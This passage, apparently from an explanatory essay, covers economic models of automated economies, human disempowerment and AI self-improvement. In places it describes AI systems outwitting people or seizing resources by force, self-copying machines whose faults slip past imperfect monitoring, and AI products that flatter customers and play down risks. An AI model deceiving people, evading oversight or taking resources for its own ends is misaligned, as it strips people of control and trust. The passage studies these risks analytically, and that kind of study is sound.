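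He also mentioned the number of independent powers. If each actor independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent with two actors but only about 36 per cent with twenty. Sometimes one supplier is the bottleneck. Nielsen's example is the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that replicating its machines might take well over a decade.

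But having few competitors isn't enough, since the bay has only two villages and both buy trawlers. It helps mainly when those competitors can reach an agreement or keep the technology from everyone else. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War. The two rivals restrained other countries while keeping their own arsenals, so this is weak evidence that people in general can refuse a technology.

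A long delay between adopting a technology and gaining from it also reduces the pressure to adopt it. If the second village sees a trawler being built and can have its own ready before the first catch, no one gets the lone adopter's 4, and the choice is between 3 each and 2 each. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that technologies with very general uses, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, affect military strength broadly but late, because much of the effect comes indirectly through productivity. A country might therefore hold back for years at little risk, but the delay could also hide a rival's lead until it was hard to close.

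Harm from a technology weakens the mechanism only if it also falls on the adopter. In the bay, each trawler takes 2 points from the neighbouring village, and this doesn't deter anyone. Suppose each trawler also leaks oil, which takes 1.5 points from both villages. An adopter now gains 1 and loses 1.5, so refusing is better whatever the neighbour does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It accepts the assumptions of those who favour a race, including that states act mainly to survive and know what military advantage such AI might bring, but argues that racing is still self-defeating. The danger would restrain only governments that believed in it.

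### Who decides what counts as an advantage

Scholars who hold that social groups shape technology object that a technology is "more powerful" only relative to some contest, and that people set up the contests. The air-filled bicycle tyre became an advantage because cyclists held races. A fishing season of fixed length rewards the fastest boat, but if each boat has a fixed quota, speed matters much less than low cost. Property law, accounting rules and ideas of national greatness also help determine who counts as winning. On this view, Dafoe treats the results of earlier choices as outside pressure.

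Another objection is political: people who believe that a technology is coming regardless have less reason to argue about it, and their silence benefits those who sell it. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as a product of social processes, with an antidemocratic slant. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, and observes that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative. If they buy weapons because of that belief, some weapons that seem to have spread through competitive selection may have spread through fashion.

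Dafoe accepts that, because most competitive pressure works through anticipation, one could equally well attribute the resulting behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. He also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. But he replies that a society can't define every contest it will face. Japan's rulers could put the samurai at the top of their own social order, but they couldn't decide how naval guns would work or whether the Americans would bring them. He adds that telling reformers they can change anything doesn't help them, because they may waste their effort where the system resists change most.

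The reply works best when there is an actual outside rival. It is weaker when the threat is only imagined, because if every peacetime adoption counts as preparation for some future war, none could count against the theory. Milner and Solstad partly avoid this problem by checking whether adoption speeds up when rivalry intensifies, though this test can't distinguish a justified fear from an exaggerated one.

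Both sides can accept the penalty in the bay. It is a social decision that changes which boat is worth owning. It binds the two villages that made it, but not a third fleet that comes from further down the coast and sells its fish elsewhere.

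## Economic models of production without human buyers

The villages that bought trawlers still had people to sell their fish to. In theory, production could continue even if people bought nothing. Several economic models describe a machine-only economy, which requires machines that can build at least as many machines as wear out, with no paid human help. Most of these models leave open whether anyone would have a reason to run such an economy.

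### Robots that mine their own steel

The mathematician John von Neumann built the best-known model of this kind in the 1930s. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (reprinted in a 1971 collection on growth theory), he assumed that producers make goods mainly out of other goods. Production can be circular, with two goods each helping to make the other. He wanted to find out which of the possible processes an economy would use. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. It contains only processes with inputs and outputs, so a household could appear only as a process that turns food into labour.

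A simple model with one kind of robot and one material shows how production can grow without human buyers. Suppose each robot produces 3 tonnes of steel in a round and then wears out, and a new robot takes 2 tonnes to make. The robots do all the mining, smelting and assembly. A hundred robots produce 300 tonnes, which make 150 robots. Those produce 450 tonnes, which make 225. The number of robots grows by half each round without anyone buying anything.

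Now suppose people take a share s of the steel for their own use. If there are N robots in one round, the number in the next is

3N(1 − s)/2

When s is a third, this equals N, so growth is zero. If people take more than a third, the robots eventually disappear. These robots keep working without human demand, which uses up steel that would otherwise become robots. Their numbers therefore grow fastest when people take nothing.

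HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives the general rule, g = (1 − c)r, where g is the growth rate, r is the rate of profit and c is the fraction of profits that owners consume. Building a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel and the robot produces 3, so the rate of profit is 50 per cent. Growth is 25 per cent if owners consume half their profits and zero if they consume all of them. Owners who take a third of the steel are consuming all the profit, because the other two-thirds only replace worn-out robots.

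The example sets no limit on ore, energy or land. At 50 per cent growth a round, there would be more than a hundred times as many robots after twelve rounds. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that the world could build on roughly a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy. Growth like this would therefore end fairly soon even with generous limits, but it need not end in collapse. If poorer ore reduced each robot's yield to 2 tonnes, the robots would exactly replace themselves and could continue without customers, though at 1.9 tonnes they would slowly disappear.

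The condition that the robots do everything is harder to meet. A steelworks needs chips, lubricants, spare parts and people who can tell why a furnace has cracked. If one essential step needs a paid person, the loop isn't closed. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* treats chips and robots as ordinary capital goods, and calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. That payback time depends on human wages, whereas growth in von Neumann's model depends on how long a population of robots takes to build another of the same size, which could be much longer.

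### People and machines in one equation

Von Neumann's model leaves largely open who gets the output when both people and machines can use it. The economist Anton Korinek took up this question in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018). Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest, but Korinek described both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that contribute to production in return. People eat food and machines use electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same", he explained in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*.

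His condition for the economy to balance is

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

Here X_h is the output that people absorb, X_m is the output that machines absorb, and together they add up to total output, Y. F gives the output the economy can produce from human labour L_h, machine labour L_m and a resource T, such as land, that nobody can reproduce. A_h and A_m measure how productive each kind of labour is.

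In a machine-only economy, X_h and L_h are zero. The condition becomes X_m = F(0, A_m L_m, T), so machines use everything they make. Korinek concluded that such an economy is feasible, which requires that production be possible without human labour and yield enough to cover the machines' upkeep. The steel robots meet both requirements if each yields at least 2 tonnes. If every product needed some human work, F would be zero and the machine-only economy would be impossible. Its feasibility therefore depends on how completely machines can replace human labour, which is more an engineering question than an economic one.

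Korinek also considered which combinations of human and machine numbers an economy can sustain. Machines compete with people for resources when they are not very productive, but can help support people when they are more productive. The resulting combination depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain resources within the property system if they started with some wealth and then produced more than people or saved more patiently. They could also gain them outside that system, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gave the example of a computer virus and noted that absorbing resources does not require consciousness.

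In later slides for *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) compared people with horses. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. Horses lost their livelihood along with their work because they owned nothing. People can own land and shares, so the comparison holds fully only if they lose their property as well as their jobs.

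Korinek also applied his framework to American national accounts. In the second quarter of 2018, consumption was 68 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and investment, which he counted as absorption by machines, was 18 per cent. But investment in those accounts includes new houses, and companies buy most machines to make things for customers, so the figure does not show that nearly a fifth of the American economy already serves machines rather than people.

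### Who would want it

Korinek's equation balances for many divisions of output between people and machines, so it cannot be used to predict which one will occur. Owners who put all the steel back into robots would never earn anything from the business. Scott Alexander's doubt about the motive for a closed loop still stands, since neither von Neumann's model nor Korinek's equation includes a motive.

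One possible reason is that the owner is willing to wait. An owner who takes nothing for ten rounds ends up with almost 58 times as many robots, and can take a third of their steel from then on. People would buy nothing during those ten rounds, but production would still serve human wants. The wait could become permanent if rival governments were building robots for defence and neither felt safe enough to stop.

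In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model how a machine-only economy could arise even though nobody wants it. Each machine in the model is hardware with software inside. The firm using the machine chooses how much electricity to give it, and the software determines how the machine divides its output. The machine makes up to h copies of itself, and the rest of its output, if any, is consumption goods. In the efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine replaces itself and everything else it makes is for people. A copying error then produces a machine with h slightly above 1, which makes more machines like itself and fewer consumption goods.

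If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines. A firm then has no reason to use electricity to make them, and they die out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and multiply faster. The only outcome that further errors cannot upset is one in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

Partial inspection does not change that outcome. Suppose buyers see a measure of how many machines a firm has produced, which may be wrong by up to a in either direction, and they scrap every machine with a reading above the normal range. A machine that makes h copies then has, on average,

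h × G(1 + a − h)

copies that escape scrapping, where G(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1 this equals 1. If h rises a little, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of detection barely changes, because only the most extreme errors would give the machine away. So there is always some slightly faulty machine that spreads.

The theorem describes the final outcome, which could take a very long time to reach. Suppose the errors follow a triangular distribution, in which large errors are rarer than small ones, and a is 0.1. The most successful faulty machine then makes 1.01 copies and escapes detection 99.5 per cent of the time, so its numbers double about every 140 generations. With a measure ten times as accurate, doubling takes about 14,000 generations, or about 70,000 years for hardware that lasts five years. Software that can move to existing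 hardware could spread much faster, but better monitoring might still delay the outcome for a long time.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, no one in a competitive market can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The paper also discusses the more familiar risk that AI agents shopping for people may misjudge what they want. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large market, but if many agents err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want, even though every purchase is made on someone's behalf.

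People in Ely and Szentes's model can unplug machines but cannot rewrite the software. They also supply the same amount of electricity whatever its price, even in the final state, where the price is zero because no machine turns electricity into anything people want. Real people would probably switch the machines off and try to build better ones.

In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested changing two other assumptions. Costs might rise as production expanded, which would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves, and people might be able to make a wider range of contracts with machines. *The Selfish Machine* offers a broader reply to evolutionary arguments about AI, which is that people can look ahead when they choose which systems to copy and can select for docility, so even a ruthless market need not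 favour selfish machines. This helps with faults that people can see, but Ely and Szentes's machines spread because their faults are too small to notice. *The Selfish Machine* also grants that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

### An economy designed to serve people

A designer could instead make human wants the goal from the start. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) assumes that no humans work in production or management. The economy's objective is to maximise human consumption weighted by price, Σ p_i x_i. Here x_i is the amount of good i left for people after production has used what it needs, and p_i is the price at which people will buy exactly that amount.

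Households do not buy mining robots, so their consumer price p is zero, and a planner who looked only at consumer prices would see no value in making them. McAllester draws on the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a good plan implies a shadow price for every such product. The shadow price is the value of one more unit, measured by the extra consumption it makes possible. In McAllester's version of the theorem, no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

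The steel robots can illustrate this if land is limited, so that each mining run needs one robot and one plot. Suppose households pay £6 for a tonne of steel. Two tonnes make a robot, so a robot's shadow price is £12. A run yields steel worth £18, so the plot is worth the remaining £6. If households stop wanting steel, its price falls to zero, and robots and plots become worthless. This is Marshall's derived demand applied to a whole economy. The demand argument is correct in such an economy, because nothing has value unless it helps to make something people want.

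It is correct only because McAllester assumed it. Suppose the planner wants as many spare robots as possible, and values each spare robot at 1 and steel for households at 0. A tonne of steel and a plot then each have a shadow price of 0.5, and every process breaks even as before.

| Planner's goal, with ten plots | Steel mined per round | Steel used for robots | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel for households | 30 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes of steel |
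| Spare robots | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 5 robots |

The same mathematics produces an efficient plan for either goal. McAllester writes that a fully automated economy "should serve humanity", which is a statement about what its designers ought to aim for. He leaves open whether a system that pursued this goal would keep pursuing it as the economy changed. Because spending gives the rich more say, he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

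### Satiated owners and idle machines

People might also stop buying because they have no wages, or because they already have all they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each per day and wants no more. When machines take over both fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and so buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

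The demand argument works on this island, though that does not help the workers. The island example also contradicts von Neumann's result, in which production grows fastest when owners consume nothing. Owners want little in both examples, but the income they do not consume buys more machines in von Neumann's economy and buys nothing on the island.

Imas also gives a larger example, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend a baseline amount that does not depend on income. If m is the average fraction of an extra dollar that people spend, output equals baseline spending divided by (1 − m). Advanced AI then reduces labour's share of income from 60 per cent to 5 per cent and lowers prices by 30 per cent.

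| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Spending from an extra dollar (m) | $0.62 | $0.235 |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | about 52 |

Output falls by nearly half, although the economy could produce far more than before. This result depends heavily on baseline spending rising only slightly. If cheaper goods had led people to raise that spending from 38 to 76.5, output would have stayed at 100.

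In this version, Imas fixes investment at zero. He then allows owners to invest what they save, which normally happens because heavy saving lowers interest rates until borrowing looks attractive. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, output drops to about 37. Companies that expect few customers also build less, which reduces spending further.

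In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, a February 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen answers no. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He relies on Say's law, the principle that producing goods generates the income to buy them. He argues that rapid progress would create extraordinary new things to buy, and that falling prices would make people's existing savings worth more. People who didn't want to consume would invest. In his view, spending would dry up only if the opportunities for both investment and consumption were quite poor, which is hard to reconcile with a technological boom.

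Cowen's case is stronger over the long run. For output to stay low, rich owners would have to find nothing they wanted to buy or build for years. Imas himself thinks output is unlikely to fall. He expects labour's share to shrink more gradually than in his example, people to find new things to want, and governments to step in. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth, and suggests a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen.

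However, Cowen's reply also weakens the demand argument. If investment can replace lost consumer spending, production does not need consumers to spend much. Owners who order robots to build more robots are running something close to von Neumann's economy. Cowen argues that most people would still be able to afford a great deal, since the AI companies' revenue has to come from somewhere. That is reasonable if the final customers are households, but if the companies earn their revenue mostly from other expanding companies, their sales are weak evidence of what most people can afford.

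In Imas's own model, owners cause a slump by saving more than companies will invest, but saving too little can also do harm. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's machinery. As software becomes longer-lasting, companies need fewer programmers. Wages fall, so the young save less and the stock of machinery shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then ends up 4.2 per cent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

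*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. Production in this economy can fall when capital becomes able to work without labour. The single firm is an extreme assumption, and the result may not hold if firms compete. All these models show that better machines do not necessarily increase output, which also depends on who receives the income and what they do with it.

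### Work that people want from other people

If people insisted on buying some things from other people, they would also have something to sell, and machines could take over less of the economy. Computers play better chess than any grandmaster, but spectators still follow human tournaments. Many people may likewise prefer human therapists or teachers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how tight that limit would be. Let f be the fraction of present-day tasks that people value only when a human being does them. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how readily consumers accept more of one thing in place of another. If machines make everything else practically unlimited and all the workers move into the human-only tasks, total output rises by a factor of

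(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If f is 25 per cent, four times as many people can work on each human-only task, so output would rise fourfold even if consumers accepted no substitutes. With σ at one-third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output rises eightfold. They consider an f of 5 to 10 per cent and a σ of 0.7 more realistic, and with those values output rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand or more.

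Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise would qualify if it took less than about eight years. They therefore rate it "very unlikely" that a taste for human work would prevent explosive growth. The formula probably overstates the gain, because no machine makes anything in unlimited quantities and shortages of energy or land would reduce it. The formula also assumes that people's spending still determines prices. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI systems able to own property might spend it on goods made without human labour. They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if human tastes held down GDP.

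## Whether people would keep ownership and spending power in an automated economy

People who prefer a human therapist or teacher can sustain that work only if they have money to spend on it, and most people get their money from wages. Whether people would keep the income and property to pay for it therefore depends on how much they can still earn and, if that is little, on who owns the machines.

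### What workers could still earn

Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, workers' share of American income had already fallen to its lowest level on record. AI is probably not the main reason. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains that explain the gap between workers' income and profits largely predate the AI boom.

AI could widen the gap. In an economic model by the AI company Anthropic, the use of AI increases demand for capital, which raises both the return on capital and its share of income. In the mildest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme, it is 32.4 per cent higher, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026), which describes the outcome for workers as the same pay and a third less of the total. Those workers could buy as much as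 before, but companies would have more reason to cater to owners of capital.

Wages might hold up better in the long run if people tire of what machines make. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied people are:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of goods made by capital, L is the quantity made by human labour, and each extra unit of either is worth less to buyers than the one before. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, and L stays at 1, labour gets about 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Labour's share rises because people end up with so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

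Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero eventually, and takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms. The formula probably overstates how well workers will do, because it treats everything machines make as a single good, when machines may keep producing new kinds of goods that people haven't yet tired of.

### How work gives people influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. The argument begins with wages. Companies pay people to work, people spend the money, and companies make what people will buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, so does households' share of total spending, and companies produce for whoever has the money instead.

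Governments depend on people's work too. They get most of their revenue from taxes on workers and companies, and they need people as officials, police and soldiers. This gives them a reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and fairly content. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets most of its revenue from a source like oil, and so has less reason to care what taxpayers think. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and used AI for its administration and defence, would be in a similar position. Citizens might still vote, but they could no longer disrupt the government by refusing to work.

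Culture is the third part of the argument. So far, people have produced and passed on nearly all ideas, and ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. If AI systems write most of what people read and become their daily companions, ideas that are bad for people but do well among machines could spread.

Normally, one of these systems can correct another. When companies mistreat people, voters can demand a law, and when a government is corrupt, journalists and businesses can oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues think these checks could fail together. Rich AI companies could pay for lobbying and favourable media coverage, and a government that relied on their taxes would hesitate to restrain them. A public used to AI might see nothing wrong with handing it more decisions.

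Each step is plausible, but the argument is conceptual and gives little idea of how strong the effects would be. Rentier states also vary widely. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that a government can keep serving its citizens after its revenue stops depending on their work, at least if its institutions were already strong. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and ministries, so it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' labor either.

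### How fast the human share could fall

In the preprint *Growth Without Us* (August 2026), Sharma calculates how the human ownership share would change. The central result is that when the return on wealth equals the economy's growth rate, the share falls at the rate at which people consume out of their wealth.

To see why, suppose people have no wages and live on what they own. Their wealth earns a return r each year, and they spend a fraction c of it. It therefore grows at r − c. If the economy's total wealth grows at g, the human ownership share changes at the rate

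r − c − g

When r equals g, the two cancel and leave −c. If people spend 3 per cent of their wealth a year, their share then falls by 3 per cent a year and halves in ln 2 / 0.03, or about 23 years. The table shows the effect of other returns if total wealth grew by 5 per cent a year and people still spent 3 per cent.

| Return on wealth | Growth of people's wealth | Change in the human ownership share |
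|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% a year | Halves in about 17 years |
| 5% | 2% a year | Halves in about 23 years |
| 7% | 4% a year | Halves in about 69 years |
| 8% | 5% a year | Stays the same |

People keep their share of wealth only if their rate of return exceeds the economy's growth rate by at least the percentage of their wealth they spend each year. Their share could also shrink if they earn less than other owners. An investor who insists that a person check every decision might earn two percentage points less a year than one who lets AI act alone, which would reduce their share as much as spending another 2 per cent of their wealth.

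The formula treats returns and growth as separate numbers, but they are linked. The wealth that people don't own must belong to someone or something else, which might be AI systems with legal rights or automated funds like the one Scott Alexander imagined. Suppose these owners earn the same return as people and reinvest all of it. If people's share is h, total wealth then grows at r − ch, and their share falls at the rate c(1 − h). Returns therefore roughly equal growth only once people own little. If people start with 90 per cent and spend 3 per cent a year, their share takes about 73 years to fall to half. Starting from 99 per cent, it takes about 153 years, and if they own everything, it does not fall.

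Much therefore depends on whether non-humans ever begin to own property. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which they do. AI systems respect people's property, and people and AI systems both accumulate machines and buildings, but the human part of the economy gradually becomes a negligible fraction of the whole.

### A smaller share of a larger total

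A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poorer. Suppose returns and economic growth are both 10 per cent a year, and people spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year. In the 23 years it takes for their share to halve, their wealth and consumption grow fivefold. Nick Bostrom has similarly argued that, with superintelligence, even a tiny share of an enormous economy could be a fortune. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little overall influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

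People could grow richer in an automated economy and still be able to buy less of anything in fixed supply. Ikeuchi's *Economics in the Age of AI* describes a thought experiment in which AI and robots make nearly everything, but land, convenient locations, rare metals and political influence remain scarce. If the price of land rises at 10 per cent a year along with the economy, people whose wealth grows at 7 per cent a year will have nearly five times as much money after 23 years but will be able to afford only about half as much land. When buyers compete for something that nobody can produce more of, their share of total wealth matters more than the amount they have.

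Bostrom's point also assumes that the growing economy would not harm human owners. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) disputes this. If people got only minimal wages and no profits, almost all demand would come from companies' own investment. Such an economy would serve no purpose, and would exist because competition had favoured the companies that grew fastest. The paper argues that senior managers and owners of capital would be harmed too. That could happen in a machine-only economy, but only if owners lost their legal power to take profits or never used it. One reason they might not use it, according to the paper, is that people often invest for motives other than consumption.

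### Would people stop being owners?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, he grants that human wages would disappear but says income from capital would remain. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition among them would push their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more computing power. If their pay stayed high anyway, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

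He also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners. A person can let AI invest without supervision and still keep the proceeds. He expects h in the ownership formula to stay at 1.

Kulveit and his co-authors replied to him online that it is hard to own part of everything while an economy is being transformed. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a good argument against expecting everybody to share in the gains, but a weaker one for expecting AI systems to get them, since those who are allowed to invest are also people.

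They also said that property and tax-funded incomes depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. But if the state stopped protecting property and incomes, it would do much more harm in an economy without wages. People who lose their savings today can usually keep working, whereas someone who can't work and loses a pension may go hungry.

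Finally, they pointed out that ownership can become nominal. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. People could likewise remain the registered owners of a company whose profits they never managed to withdraw. If they had no enforceable claim to the company's wealth, it would no longer count as part of the human ownership share.

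The history of property law offers evidence for both sides. English aristocrats owned much of the country before the Industrial Revolution and were well connected politically. The law continued to protect their estates while production moved from fields to factories, so property rights can survive a very large economic change. But David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out that most of the new wealth went to other people. Property law could not guarantee the aristocrats a share of what others built. In Russia in 1917, it did not protect even the land that landowners already had.

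### Would people still decide?

Davidson makes the same kind of argument about politics. He agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour might neglect them, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If developers have learned to make AI do what its users want, these people can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control, and agree to stop if so.

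He thinks such an agreement would be fairly easy to keep because the same few parties deal with one another repeatedly. In the example of the two fishing villages, a village that breaks an agreement not to buy a trawler scores 4 instead of 3 that year, but if its neighbour then buys one too, both score 2 in every later year. Cheating therefore gains the village 1 point once and loses it 1 point every year after that. If it values next year's catch more than half as much as this year's, and discounts each later year at the same rate, it does better by keeping its word, even without a penalty. This reasoning fails if one season with a trawler is enough to drive the other village out of the bay for good. A country that expected a decisive lead from AI might think it was in that position.

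Kulveit and his co-authors expect governments and companies to use AI that serves the institution rather than the person at its head, and they see many leaders as servants of the organisations they nominally run. British monarchs, for example, kept the title long after losing most of their power. But Charles I went to war with Parliament and was beheaded, so people did notice the monarchy losing power. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. Knowing about a danger is not always enough, as slow progress on climate change shows, though a climate agreement needs the cooperation of many more countries and companies than Davidson has in mind.

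Davidson also replies that gradual change leaves time to respond. People could watch the problem develop and use AI to understand it, and each citizen might have an AI that represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar, and would also measure AI's influence in each area, limit it where necessary and make democratic decisions faster. Both sides therefore agree that AI could strengthen oversight, but they disagree about whether people would use it that way without a deliberate effort.

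Davidson himself describes how people might lose their ownership and spending power. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Most sell AI that flatters customers and plays down distant risks, because customers like it. People gradually come to believe that an AI may reasonably use resources for its own ends. A minority invests carefully and wants the truth, but it shrinks because its members are less keen to deploy AI or found AI companies. This scenario is awkward for the demand argument because companies give customers what they pay for at every stage.

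Davidson guesses that this sort of outcome, in which everyone loses power even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is an informed guess after a couple of days' work, not an estimate from data. Even if he is right, a small group could still end up with most of the power, leaving everyone else with little. If a thousand people owned everything, the human ownership share would still be 100 per cent, but production would respond only to what those people wanted.

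### Income, ownership and control

Most proposals to prevent this replace wages with some other source of spending power. In Ikeuchi's thought experiment, a universal basic income supports the unemployed and gives people money with which to express their preferences. It could also include quotas of energy, access to health care and education, and a right to refuse the use of one's data. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that if AI causes mass unemployment, governments will need a wealth tax and a basic income to limit inequality and sustain demand for what AI produces.

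Companies also have a collective interest in this. Ikeuchi cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas on a possible trap in which each company gains by replacing staff with AI, but all lose customers when most do so. A company that kept paying its workers would bear the full cost, while most of the extra spending would go to other firms.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes raising the money through a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the government would collect at the point of sale. Imas prefers his public investment fund, since he thinks a tax on AI companies would discourage investment. The Alaska Permanent Fund is an existing example of such a fund. Like a private owner, a public fund keeps its share of total wealth only if it reinvests enough of its returns to match the growth of that wealth. If a fund earns 7 per cent while total wealth grows by 5, it can pay out 2 per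 cent a year without losing share. If returns only equal growth, any dividend reduces its share.

A tax on wealth that people do not own could stop the human share of wealth from shrinking towards zero. Suppose a government takes a fraction t of that wealth each year and gives it to people, who spend a fraction c of their own wealth each year. If all owners earn equal returns, the human share settles at t/c. If people spend 3 per cent a year, a tax of 1 per cent would hold their share at a third, and a tax of 3 per cent would eventually return all wealth to them. Modest taxes could make a large difference over time, provided that the government can find the wealth and still wants to tax it.

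Foreigners may come to own much of an automated country's capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which pricing power pushes the rent from AI to a quarter of output. If the government leaves this rent untaxed, foreigners come to own about 80 per cent of the country's capital. With a digital levy and a withholding tax, they own a little over 40 per cent. When the rent approaches half of output, a government that leaves it untaxed comes close to insolvency, and even the full set of policies only keeps foreign ownership below 60 per cent. The model shows that a country can lose much of its capital while its tax revenue still looks healthy, so the paper recommends watching ownership as well as revenue. The foreign owners are still people, so this is not a model of machines displacing humanity.

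People could also have spending power without having control. Ikeuchi warns that even if everybody has enough income, a gap in power may remain between those who control AI systems and those who only have access to them. O'Neill and colleagues would go further than redistribution and govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage together. They also favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts by itself. People who depend on a monthly payment can choose among the products on sale, but they need a vote, in a legislature or at a shareholders' meeting, to influence which machines are built next.

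## Whether AI that improves itself would stop depending on demand

Voters and shareholders can influence the next generation of machines as long as people design those machines or pay for them. The self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, could take over the design, but it would not automatically supply the money. An AI company whose researchers were all machines might still close if its money ran out.

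### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the runaway argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

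Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. On his account, human demand would bring the machine into existence, and his proviso about docility applies once it exists.

Tom Davidson's more recent version assumes only a machine that matches the best human scientists at AI research. He suggests that fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest advances today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with such a machine could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could help design the next. Progress could become two to twenty times faster, according to estimates based on interviews with AI researchers. Some of Davidson's own estimates go much further, to a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year.

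But a million copies of an AI would not necessarily achieve a million times as much as one. Many would try the same ideas, and all would have to share the same computers for their experiments. They would also make the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have an equation for this problem. In the version used by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the rate at which AI methods improve is

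dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

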